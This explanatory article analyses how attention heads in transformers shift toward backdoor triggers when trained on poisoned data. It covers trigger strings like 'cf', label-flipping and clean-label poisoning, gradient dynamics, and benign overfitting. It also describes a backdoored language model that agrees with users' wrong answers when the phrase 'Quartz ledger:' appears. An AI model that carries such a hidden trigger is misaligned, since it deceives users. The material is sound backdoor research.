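# How attention learns to focus on triggers in transformers trained on backdoored data

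## Backdoored training data and the attention mechanism

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a patch of an image or some other property the attacker picks. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training set so that the model learns the attacker's rule along with its ordinary task. Most language models and many image models are transformers, neural networks in which a mechanism called attention moves information between parts of the input. A trigger in the middle of a text can usually change the model's answer only through attention. Researchers have therefore studied how training on poisoned data affects attention, and when attention comes to concentrate on the trigger.

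### A backdoor in a film-review classifier

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,000 film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative". An attacker takes ten of the negative reviews, inserts the meaningless string "cf" somewhere in each, and changes their labels to positive. Every review containing "cf" is now labeled positive, even though the rest of its text is negative. If the attack works, the trained model still classifies an ordinary negative review as negative, but classifies the same review as positive when "cf" is added.

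In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used the strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. Their backdoored model gave a test sentence complaining about a lifeless film a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the probability to 100%. They chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor in unrelated texts, where someone would notice, and later training on clean text would tend to overwrite the backdoor.

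Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) count only test examples whose true label differs from the attacker's target. Without this restriction, even a clean model can have a high attack success rate. If the target is "positive", a clean model that is 95% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews would score 50% on the whole set, but 5% on the negative reviews alone. In the experiments of Kurita and colleagues, a clean model classified 4.2% of triggered negative reviews as positive, which is its ordinary error. The simplest of their poisoned models reached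 100%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 91.5%.

The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. It is 1% in the example above. Papers differ on the denominator. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) divides by the whole poisoned training set, whereas *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) divides by the number of clean examples. At 1%, the two definitions give almost the same figure. With 300 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, the rate is 23% by the first definition and 30% by the second.

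Generative models, which write text instead of choosing a label, can also carry backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small language models trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In some training examples, Khilar put the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. Attack success, the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, was close to 1.00, and clean accuracy was about 0.88.

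### Flipped labels and correct labels

The attacker in the film-review example changed labels. Gupta and Krishna (2023) call this label flipping in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, and compare it with clean-label poisoning, where the attacker inserts the trigger only into examples that already belong to the target class. A clean-label attacker would put "cf" into favourable reviews and leave them marked positive, so anyone who checks the labels by hand will find nothing wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "label flipping" more broadly for any attack that alters training labels, including attacks that use no trigger and make the whole model worse.

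Clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, need far more poisoned data than backdoors that flip labels. Gupta and Krishna poisoned a sentiment dataset of about 60,600 training examples and used it to train a classifier based on the language model BERT. Fewer than 300 examples with flipped labels, under 0.5% of the data, gave an attack success rate of 100%. The clean-label attack needed almost 3,000. On a dataset of spam emails, it needed more than 10,000, and accuracy on clean data fell to 52.5% because adding so many examples to one class had unbalanced the training set.

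Kirci and Gursoy attribute the gap to how well the rest of the text predicts the label. The other words in a favourable review already predict its positive label, so learning the trigger "cf" does little to improve the model's predictions. Their results fit this explanation. When they put triggers into the target-class examples that a separate model rated least likely to belong to that class, attack success rose well above what random selection achieved. Gupta and Krishna got a similar effect by rewording target-class examples until a model misclassified them, which cut the amount of poisoned data needed to as little as a fifth. In both cases the labels stayed correct, and the trigger became a more useful predictor because the other words were less predictive.

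### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector. In an attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at one position with the keys of all the tokens, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the position. In matrix form:

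Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d_k is the length of a key. For a single reading position with query q, the attention logit of token t is ℓ_t = q · k_t / √d_k. The softmax turns the logits into attention weights,

s_t = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

which are all positive and add up to 1. The query and key matrices affect the logits only through their product, the query-key matrix W = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Values play no part in the logits of that layer. So W determines how much attention each token gets, and the value matrix determines what the token contributes once it has that attention.

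Attention divides the dot product of each query and key by √d_k to help training. If the entries of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors tend to produce larger logits. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small and learning stalls.

Suppose the input has three tokens, "dull film cf", d_k is 4, and the reading position has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) for "dull", (1, −1, 0, 0) for "film" and (0, 0, 1, −1) for "cf". The dot products of the query with these keys are 2, 0 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If training moves the key of "cf" to (0, 0, 3, 3), its logit rises to 3 and the weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84.

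To get from weights to a prediction, give each token a score γ_t, the amount it would contribute to the output if it received all the attention. The output is then the sum of s_t γ_t, and a positive sum means a positive review. Let "dull" score −2 and "film" 0. The result depends on both the weight and the score of "cf":

| Attention weight on "cf" | Token score of "cf" | Output | Predicted label |
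|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | +2 | −0.73 | negative |
| 0.84 | +2 | +1.46 | positive |
| 0.21 | +8 | +0.54 | positive |
| 0.84 | 0 | −0.23 | negative |

Both middle rows show working backdoors, but attention concentrates on the trigger in only one of them. In the last row, the trigger receives most of the attention, but the prediction remains correct.

Real transformers have many attention heads, which are parallel units in a layer with their own query, key and value matrices. The base version of BERT has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Sometimes only a few heads attend strongly to a trigger, and averaging across heads can easily hide this. For example, if one head in a layer of 12 gives the trigger a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.05, the layer's average is only about 0.12. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. This network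 can help a model recognise "cf", but only attention can carry that information to another position, and a small attention weight may be enough to do so.

### Which positions can attend to a trigger

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and feeds its final vector to the classification layer. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so [CLS] can attend to a trigger anywhere in the review. So can every other token, which means the trigger's influence may reach [CLS] indirectly. For example, "film" can pick up information from the trigger "cf" in an early layer, and [CLS] can pick it up from "film" in a later one. An attention map of the last layer could then show [CLS] attending to a harmless word even though the backdoor works.

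The information [CLS] gathers depends on the training task. Devlin and colleagues note that its vector does not represent a sentence meaningfully until fine-tuning, which adapts a general model to one task. Before fine-tuning, BERT uses [CLS] to predict whether one passage follows another, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that at that stage the token draws most of its context from around the boundary between the two passages. If the data for a sentiment task are poisoned, fine-tuning trains [CLS] to collect information about the trigger as well as sentiment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that the [CLS] vector discards useful information held in other tokens and intermediate layers.

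GPT-type generative models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The mask sets the attention logits of all later tokens to −∞, and since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get no weight. In "dull film cf", the positions of "dull" and "film" cannot attend to "cf", so their internal vectors are the same as they would be without it. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" stands at the front of the prompt, where every later token can attend to it. A trigger at the very end can affect only the last few positions. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so if the trigger's final token is also the last token of the prompt, the prediction comes from the trigger's own position and attention does not need to carry its effect to another. Comparisons of attention between BERT-type and generative models therefore have to allow for the trigger's position.

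### Three questions about attention and triggers

Attention maps show whether a trained model attends to the trigger. A researcher runs the same text with and without the trigger and compares the attention weights in each head. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, made this comparison in backdoored BERT models and found heads whose attention moved from ordinary words to the trigger. Researchers also need to test clean models, because a strange string such as "cf" might draw attention even without a backdoor.

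As the last row of the table shows, an attention map can't establish whether the backdoor depends on that attention, so testing this requires an intervention. Lyu also removed the heads with shifted attention and measured how many triggered inputs the models then classified correctly. Activation patching is a more precise intervention that replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another, for example by giving a triggered input the attention weights of its clean twin. In both of the working backdoors in the table, setting the weight on "cf" to zero turns the output negative. Restoring the original weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 instead disables only the backdoor that had concentrated attention on the trigger, while the one with the high token score still works. Zeroing therefore tests whether the trigger's effect passes through a head at all, and restoring the weights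 tests whether the extra attention is necessary.

The same caution applies to evidence from weights. Khilar could name a token of the trigger from changes in a model's early layers for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Yet attack success was still 0.97 after Khilar reset all the examined weights to their values before fine-tuning, so the backdoor did not need the weights that identified its trigger.

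It is hard to tell from a finished model how the pattern arose during training. Training may have raised the token score of "cf" before the attention shifted or after, and either order could produce the same weights. Mathematicians can sometimes derive the order for a simplified transformer by following gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error. In larger models, researchers save copies during training and measure attention, token scores and attack success in each. Loss curves offer coarser evidence. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare how fast image models learn poisoned and clean examples, but a falling loss on the poisoned examples could come from changes in the query-key weights, the values or the feed-forward layers.

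## How a gradient step moves attention toward a trigger

A training step's effect on attention is easiest to follow in a transformer with one layer, one attention head and one position that produces the answer. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a model, and *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) uses it to study wrong labels. Neither paper is about backdoors, but the same gradient applies to any token, including a trigger.

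### A one-layer model

The input is a list of token vectors x_1, …, x_T, which form the rows of a matrix X. A separate vector p, the prediction token, does the job of BERT's [CLS]. The query-key matrix W turns p into a query, q = Wᵀp, and the attention logit of token t is ℓ_t = x_t · q. (The model omits the division by √d_k, which would only rescale W.) An output vector ν combines the value matrix with the classification layer and gives each token its score, γ_t = ν · x_t. The model's output is

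f(X) = Σ_t s_t γ_t, with s = softmax(Xq).

A positive output means the label +1 and a negative output means −1.

Training changes W but not ν. Sakamoto and Sato fixed ν so that whatever the model learned could be attributed to attention alone. They compare this setting to methods that adapt an already trained model by training only its attention weights or a few added input tokens. Fixing ν is a limitation for studying backdoors, because ν must give the trigger a score before training begins, whereas a model that also trains its output layer has to learn that score.

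### The push on each logit

The loss for an input with label y and output f is log(1 + exp(−y f)), which is small when f is far from zero and has the same sign as y.

Suppose the logit of token t rises slightly. The softmax gives t more attention and takes it from the other tokens in proportion to what they have. In symbols, s_t changes at the rate s_t(1 − s_t), and the weight s_u of any other token changes at the rate −s_t s_u. Multiplying each rate by the token's score and adding them up gives the effect on the output:

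∂f/∂ℓ_t = s_t γ_t − s_t Σ_u s_u γ_u = s_t (γ_t − f).

The effect on the loss also depends on how wrong the model is. Let g = 1/(1 + exp(y f)), which is the absolute slope |ℓ′| of the loss and also the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Gradient descent then pushes the logit of token t by an amount proportional to

g · y · s_t (γ_t − f).

The output f is the attention-weighted average of the scores, so the last factor compares a token's score with the average for its sequence. When the label is positive, tokens that score above this average gain attention and the others lose it; a negative label reverses this. A trigger therefore gains attention when its score lies further in the direction of the attacker's label than the current output does. The gain is larger if the model still gets the example wrong or if the token already receives a fair amount of attention.

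This rule does not depend on the simplifications. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives it for a general single head, where the match between a token's value vector and the error signal replaces the score. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) compares it to replicator dynamics in evolutionary theory, where a type spreads when its fitness exceeds the population's average. However, that paper's theorems concern models whose values are also trained.

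### From logits to the query-key matrix

Gradient descent cannot set each logit separately, because all of them come from the same matrix W. Since ℓ_t = pᵀWx_t, one example with step size η changes W by

ΔW = η · g · y · p (Σ_t s_t (γ_t − f) x_t)ᵀ.

The update from one example is the outer product of a column vector, p, and a row vector, which is a weighted sum of the example's token vectors. The weights are positive for tokens that should gain attention and negative for tokens that should lose it. With many examples, gradient descent averages their updates.

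The new W applies to every input. The logit of a token with vector x changes by η‖p‖² times the dot product of x with that weighted sum, including the factors g and y. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar logit changes, even in different sequences. In this model the string "cf" has the same vector in every poisoned review, so the contributions from all of those reviews add up, while a word that occurs in only one review gets a contribution from that review alone. This is why a trigger in 1% of the data can still gain attention quickly.

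### Why the updates shrink

In a sequence of two tokens, let s be the attention on the first. The push on its logit is then proportional to s(1 − s)(γ_1 − γ_2). The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when attention is even, 0.09 when s is 0.9 and about 0.01 when s is 0.99. Sakamoto and Sato show that, as a result, the gap between the logits of the relevant token and the others grows steadily at first, and later only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. A corollary in *Echo* (2026) states that the gradient with respect to the query is exactly zero when one token has all the attention.

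Saturation can help or hinder a backdoor. A trigger that starts with an attention weight of 0.001 gets a very small update, however wrong the model's answer is, because s_t multiplies the whole expression. But clean examples stop changing W once attention has settled on their relevant tokens. Sakamoto and Sato point out that a small number of mislabelled examples can then dominate the updates, so each group's influence on a given step may not match its share of the data.

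### A worked example

*Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Wang and Arora, 2025) proves when a trigger captures attention. The example below simplifies its data model. Every sequence has four tokens, and its true class is positive. In a clean sequence, one relevant token carries the class signal, a vector of length 1, and has a score of 1. The other three tokens contain random noise in the full model, but here they are zero vectors and score 0.

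The attacker poisons a share β of the sequences by replacing one of these three tokens with a trigger and changing the label to negative. The trigger's vector is orthogonal to the class signal and has length α, the trigger strength. The trigger's score is −α. The prediction token p has length 1 and stays fixed. W starts at zero, so every token begins with an attention weight of 0.25.

Let α = 2 and β = 0.1. A clean sequence has the output 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the label +1, which makes g = 1/(1 + e^0.25) = 0.4378. The push on the relevant token is

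0.4378 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0821.

A poisoned sequence has the output 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −0.25 and the label −1, so g is again 0.4378. The pushes are

- on the trigger: 0.4378 × (−1) × 0.25 × (−2 + 0.25) = 0.1916
- on the relevant token: 0.4378 × (−1) × 0.25 × (1 + 0.25) = −0.1368

The relevant token appears in all sequences, so its logit changes by 0.9 × 0.0821 − 0.1 × 0.1368 = 0.060, times the step size. The trigger appears only in the poisoned tenth, but its length counts twice: once when the update adds its vector to W, and again when the model multiplies W by that vector to compute the logit. Its logit rises by 0.1 × 0.1916 × 2² = 0.077. Other values of α and β give different results:

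| Trigger strength α | Poisoning rate β | Change in trigger's logit | Change in relevant token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.0125 | +0.061 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.306 | −0.005 |

*All changes are for the first step and scale with the step size.*

In the second row, a poisoned sequence has an output of 0, so g is 0.5 and the trigger's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.0125. Halving the trigger's strength cuts the rise to about a sixth because strength affects both the score and the length. The relevant token's logit falls by 0.0125 from the poisoned sequences but rises by 0.0739 from the clean ones.

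A token's attention weight can fall even when its logit rises. With a step size of 10 and α of 2, the trigger's weight in a poisoned sequence rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and the relevant token's weight reaches 0.31. When α is 1, the trigger's weight falls to 0.23 because the relevant token's logit has risen much more. The output on the poisoned sequence moves from 0 to +0.14, toward the true class rather than the attacker's label.

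In the last row, the poisoned sequences lower the relevant token's logit by 0.4 × 0.1368 = 0.0547, while the clean ones raise it by only 0.6 × 0.0821 = 0.0493. The two effects cancel at a poisoning rate of 37.5%. The model still gets clean sequences right here because their other tokens score exactly zero. If those tokens contained noise, a model that attended less to the relevant token would make mistakes. Wang and Arora's simulations, which include noise, produced the same three outcomes: a working backdoor, no backdoor when the trigger was weak, and a backdoor that reduced clean accuracy when the poisoning rate was high.

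The same arithmetic partly explains why clean-label attacks need more poisoned data. Suppose the attacker puts a trigger of strength 1 into sequences that truly are negative, where the relevant token scores −1. The output before training is −0.5, which is already partly right, so g is only 0.378. The trigger is also closer to the average. Its push is 0.378 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.047, compared with 0.125 when the attacker flips the label, and the relevant token gets an equal push. This agrees with Kirci and Gursoy's explanation. The 2.6-fold difference in push is well below Gupta and Krishna's roughly tenfold gap, but they trained a whole classifier for many steps.

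The example has one class and no noise, so the model cannot fit a poisoned sequence by memorising its accidental features. It also assumes that the trigger's score under ν already favours the negative class. With α = 2, the output on a poisoned sequence is −0.25 before any training, so the model predicts the attacker's label even with uniform attention. The example therefore shows how attention shifts toward a trigger with a known score, but not how the trigger gets that score.

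### Max-margin token selection

The first step does not determine where attention ends up. For the long run, Tarzanagh and colleagues connected the one-layer model to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. In their version, the SVM separates the best token of each training sequence from the other tokens in the same sequence. The best token is the one with the highest value of y · γ_t, so it is the token that would lower the loss most if it received all the attention. (They include the label in their definition of a token's score.)

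With p fixed, the SVM problem for the query-key matrix is to find the W with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, such that

pᵀW(x_best − x_t) ≥ 1

for every other token t in every training sequence. In words, the best token's logit must exceed all the others by at least 1. Any multiple of a solution keeps the same order of tokens, so what matters is the direction of W. The solution is the direction that gives the largest gap for a given size of W.

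Training tends toward this direction because the loss has no minimum at any finite W. With ν fixed, the loss would be lowest if each best token had an attention weight of exactly 1, but the softmax always gives the other tokens some weight, so gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making W larger. As W grows, the attention on the wrong tokens shrinks exponentially with the gap between logits. The sequences with the smallest gaps then account for most of the loss that training can still remove, and later updates mainly widen those gaps. Logistic regression behaves similarly when a line can separate its two classes.

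Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the broadest form of the result for a "regularization path", the series of weights that minimise the loss under a limit on their size as that limit grows. If each input sequence has a single best token and some W can separate these tokens, the path converges in direction to the SVM solution. They also show that training W with p fixed follows the same course as training p directly if the starting points and step sizes match.

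Gradient descent itself has weaker guarantees, because it can settle on a token that is better than its neighbours (the tokens whose logits are exactly 1 below its own in the SVM solution) but not the best in the sequence. If training starts with large enough weights and close enough to the direction that selects such a token, it converges to that direction. The 2023 paper proves convergence to the globally best direction only when the training set has one sequence and all tokens other than the best have equal scores.

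Later papers widened the conditions:

- Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, let each sequence have its own query vector. They prove that a separating W exists for almost all datasets when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are training sequences, and at least T − 1. They also prove global convergence if the first gradient step already separates the best tokens and later steps continue to do so. In 500 random trials at each of several dimensions, with five sequences of five tokens, the share that reached the global solution approached 100% as the dimension grew.
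- Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, prove global convergence for many sequences from any starting direction, if the starting weights are small. Their tokens must be nearly orthogonal, and all tokens in a sequence except the best must have equal scores.
- Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, train the query and key matrices separately, as real transformers do. Training then favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to give W a simpler, low-rank structure. This proof also assumes equal scores for the other tokens, and it needs special starting weights.

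How fast attention approaches the limit depends on the step size. Vasudeva and colleagues use normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the updates don't shrink as the gradients do. The size of W then grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and the distance between its direction and the SVM direction falls at least as fast as t^(−3/4). Ordinary gradient descent is much slower. In a related minimal model with squared-error loss, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) finds that the size of the query-key weights grows with the logarithm of training time. Each further increase of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before, so a real training run may stop well short of the limit.

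Tarzanagh and colleagues found some evidence of the same tendency in a full model when they trained a vision transformer from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The [CLS] token's attention was spread widely at first, then concentrated on a few image patches as the norm of the last layer's query-key matrix grew. This is consistent with the theory, but because all the other weights were training too, the experiment can't show that the theory's mechanism caused the change. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* also shows that when the output layer is nonlinear, the best solution may combine several tokens instead of selecting one.

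### What the SVM limit implies for poisoned data

None of these SVM papers discusses backdoors. What follows is an inference from their theorems, applied to the four-token example.

In a clean sequence, the best token is the relevant one. In a poisoned sequence the label is −1, so multiplying the scores by the label gives α for the trigger, −1 for the relevant token and 0 for the rest. The best token is therefore the trigger, whatever its strength. W can satisfy both conditions by ranking the trigger above the relevant token and the relevant token above everything else.

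In the SVM problem, the zero vectors always have a logit of 0, so the relevant token needs a logit of at least 1 in clean sequences. In poisoned sequences, the trigger's logit must be at least 1 higher than the relevant token's. The solution is the smallest W that meets both constraints, and it gives logits of 2 for the trigger, 1 for the relevant token and 0 for the others. With W at this size, the trigger gets 61% of the attention in a poisoned sequence. If W is three times as large, the trigger gets 95%, and the relevant token gets 87% in a clean sequence. As W grows without bound, the model approaches a complete backdoor, giving the right answer on clean inputs and the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

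A stronger trigger makes this arrangement easier for W to reach, because a longer trigger vector needs less weight to produce a logit of 2. The norm of the solution is √(1 + 4/α²), which is 2.24 for α = 1 and 1.41 for α = 2. The poisoning rate does not appear in this formula because a constraint is the same whether it comes from one sequence or a thousand.

This is consistent with the worked example, where a trigger with α = 1 lost attention in the first step, because the trigger can gain attention later in training. The trigger has the lowest score in its sequence, so every step raises its logit. The relevant token's logit rises quickly at first, but the clean sequences contribute less to the gradient as their attention saturates. The poisoned sequences are still misclassified, so they keep raising the trigger's logit and lowering the relevant token's. In the noise-free example, the trigger's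 logit eventually overtakes the relevant token's for any positive α and β. With a weak trigger or few poisoned sequences, this can take very long, and a real run would end first or fit the poisoned examples through noise. Wang and Arora's theorem covers a finite training time and noisy tokens, so it sets conditions on both α and β.

The loss also affects the path W takes during training. Tarzanagh and colleagues found that once attention has roughly settled on the best tokens, the logistic loss used here gives more influence to sequences whose best token has a low score, because the model is less confident about them. A strong trigger should therefore gain attention quickly and then stop affecting W sooner than a weak one.

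The convergence proofs in Vasudeva et al. and Sheen et al. do not apply to the example, because they require all tokens except the best to have equal scores. A clean sequence meets this condition, but in a poisoned one the relevant token scores −1 and the irrelevant ones score 0. Sheen et al. note that their proof tolerates small differences, but this difference is as large as the class signal. The regularization-path theorem does apply, since it allows any scores as long as the best token is unique, but it describes the best weights of each size, not the weights that gradient descent finds.

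Gradient descent could in principle settle on a solution that doesn't attend to the trigger. Suppose each irrelevant token has its own distinct vector instead of zero. W could then give a logit of 2 to one irrelevant token in each poisoned sequence, 1 to the relevant token and 0 to the trigger. The selected token's only neighbour would be the relevant token, which is worse for the attacker's label than the selected one, so this solution is locally optimal. Training that started near it would stay there.

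Training that starts from uniform attention is unlikely to go that way. In the example with α = 2, the first step lowers attention to the irrelevant tokens in both kinds of sequence. Every poisoned sequence also contributes to the trigger's update, while only one sequence contributes to the update for each irrelevant token that has its own vector.

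## What attention learns when labels are flipped without a trigger

Training sets contain wrong labels even when nobody attacks them. For example, an annotator might misread a sarcastic film review and mark it positive. No string like "cf" distinguishes that review from the others, so a model can fit the wrong label only by memorising something peculiar to the review. Sakamoto and Sato worked out what attention does with such errors. Their setting is a natural comparison for backdoors because it has flipped labels but no trigger.

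### Relevant, confusing and irrelevant tokens

Each of their training sequences has T tokens, and each token is a vector with d entries. The two classes have signal vectors that are orthogonal and equally long, with length ‖μ‖. Every token contains fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² per entry. The tokens differ in what else they contain:

- The relevant token contains the signal vector of the true class.
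- Weakly relevant tokens contain a signal vector multiplied by a small factor ρ. One of them, the confusing token, has the vector of the wrong class.
- Irrelevant tokens contain only noise.

In a cancer scan, a patch showing a tumour would be relevant, a patch with enlarged lymph nodes weakly relevant, and normal tissue irrelevant. Each label then flips with a small fixed probability. The signal-to-noise ratio is

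SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

A noise vector is about σ√d long, so the ratio compares the lengths of signal and noise.

Gradient descent trains both the prediction token p and W, starting from small random values. The output vector ν is fixed in a direction that gives the relevant token a score favouring the true class, while the confusing token's score favours the wrong class only ρ times as strongly. Sakamoto and Sato defend this assumption by showing that a first gradient step on ν would give it the same direction if averaged over the data distribution. A step on the finite training set would also add noise from individual sequences to ν.

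### When attention fits the wrong labels

Sequences of the same class share a signal vector, so their updates to W along that vector add up. Each noise vector occurs in only one of the n training sequences. In each step, the signal's contribution to a logit therefore grows in proportion to ‖μ‖², and the contribution of the sequence's own noise grows in proportion to σ²d/n. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two, n·SNR².

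If SNR² is well above 1/n, the signal dominates. Training raises the relevant token's logit in every sequence, even though this increases the loss on the mislabelled ones. The model then predicts the true class for every training sequence, including those with flipped labels, and is almost always right on new sequences.

If SNR² is well below 1/n, the noise dominates and W can treat each sequence differently. After enough training, the model reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, but is still almost always correct on new sequences. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It is possible because random noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so what W learns about the noise in one mislabelled sequence barely affects a new one.

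The theorem guarantees that training reaches a step with these properties, but not that the model keeps them if training continues. The proof of benign overfitting also needs SNR² to be at least of order d^(−1/4) and well below 1/n, so the dimension d must be much larger than n⁴. With 20 training sequences, n⁴ is 160,000, whereas BERT's vectors have 768 entries. When SNR² is far below d^(−1/2), chance overlaps between noise vectors outweigh the signal. Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting there, where the model fits the training labels but makes more errors on new data.

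### How attention moves in each sequence

To follow attention during training, Sakamoto and Sato use the attention gap, which is the relevant token's logit minus the logit of another token t:

Λ_t = ℓ_1 − ℓ_t.

The gap changes at a speed proportional to s_1(1 − s_1), the factor that makes updates shrink as attention settles. If the other tokens have equal logits, 1/(s_1(1 − s_1)) equals 2 + 2cosh(Λ − log(T − 1)). With T in place of T − 1, this is the derivative of

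g(x) = 2x + 2sinh(x − log T).

So while the gap itself slows down, g(Λ) grows at a steady rate, and g shows how much training a given gap requires. For eight tokens and a start from uniform attention:

| Attention gap | Weight on relevant token | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 23 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 396 |

The function is nearly linear around x = log T, where the relevant token has about half the attention. Further away it is exponential, which is why the gap grows only logarithmically late in training.

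When SNR² is well below 1/n, attention in a mislabelled sequence moves in two stages. Suppose T is 8, ρ is 0.1 and there is one weakly relevant token for each class. The relevant token scores −1 in the direction of the wrong label, the confusing token +0.1 and an irrelevant token about 0. Under uniform attention, the average is −0.125. Multiplying each token's distance from this average by its attention weight gives a push of −0.109 on the relevant token, +0.028 on the confusing token and +0.016 on each irrelevant token. The main effect is to move attention from the relevant token to almost all the others.

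This first stage lasts until the relevant token's weight falls to roughly ρ times the confusing token's. The relevant token's strong score then no longer dominates the average, and the small differences among the remaining tokens start to matter. In the second stage, attention settles on the confusing token, the only token whose signal supports the wrong label. Because that signal is weak, g now grows about ρ times as fast as in a correctly labelled sequence.

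### Why generalisation can lag behind fitting

A new sequence contains none of the noise that W has memorised, so attention can find its relevant token only through the signal. With a low SNR, the signal's part of the logit is about n·SNR² times the logarithm of training time. For this part to reach a useful size, training time needs to grow by a factor of about exp(1/(n·SNR²)). Ignoring constants, this factor is about 150 when n·SNR² is 0.2, and 22,000 when it is 0.1. Fitting the training labels does not require this exponential increase, because attention can use the noise in each training sequence.

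Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay to grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and only much later gets new examples right. The comparison is limited because their ν scores tokens correctly from the start, so the model can classify many new sequences correctly even with uniform attention. The delay before attention picks out the relevant token in new sequences is exponential, but accuracy need not be low during that time.

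Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, trace delayed generalisation to a different cause. In their one-layer transformer, a trainable feed-forward network after the attention layer memorises the training labels first. They prove that the gradient on an attention logit is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, up to factors that depend on the other weights. Attention therefore almost stops learning once memorisation has brought the loss close to zero. It resumes after weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, has weakened the memorised solution. Sakamoto and Sato's model has no feed-forward network and no weight decay, so varying the weight decay in a larger transformer could help separate the two causes.

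A transformer can learn the general rule before it memorises wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 it solved nearly all the mislabelled problems correctly, and it began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000. The 38,000 correct examples share one rule, which may act like a strong signal, while a model with several layers can still memorise the exceptions later. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models trained on other arithmetic data often memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones very early in training.

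### Results on synthetic data

Sakamoto and Sato tested the theory with 20 training sequences of eight tokens, 20% flipped labels, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 1. They varied the dimension and the signal length:

| d | ‖μ‖ | SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Token selected in a mislabelled sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.87 | sometimes an irrelevant one |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | the confusing one |
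| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | the relevant one |

Sakamoto and Sato classify these results as harmful overfitting, benign overfitting and no overfitting. The training accuracy of 0.8 in the last row equals the share of correct labels. The three outcomes appear in the predicted order, but these runs do not locate the boundaries between them. In the middle row, SNR² is 0.2, four times 1/n, yet the model overfits. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not specify its constants and assumes far higher dimensions. In further runs, the ratio of ‖μ‖² to d stayed roughly constant along the boundary between fitting and ignoring the flipped labels, as the theory predicts for a fixed n.

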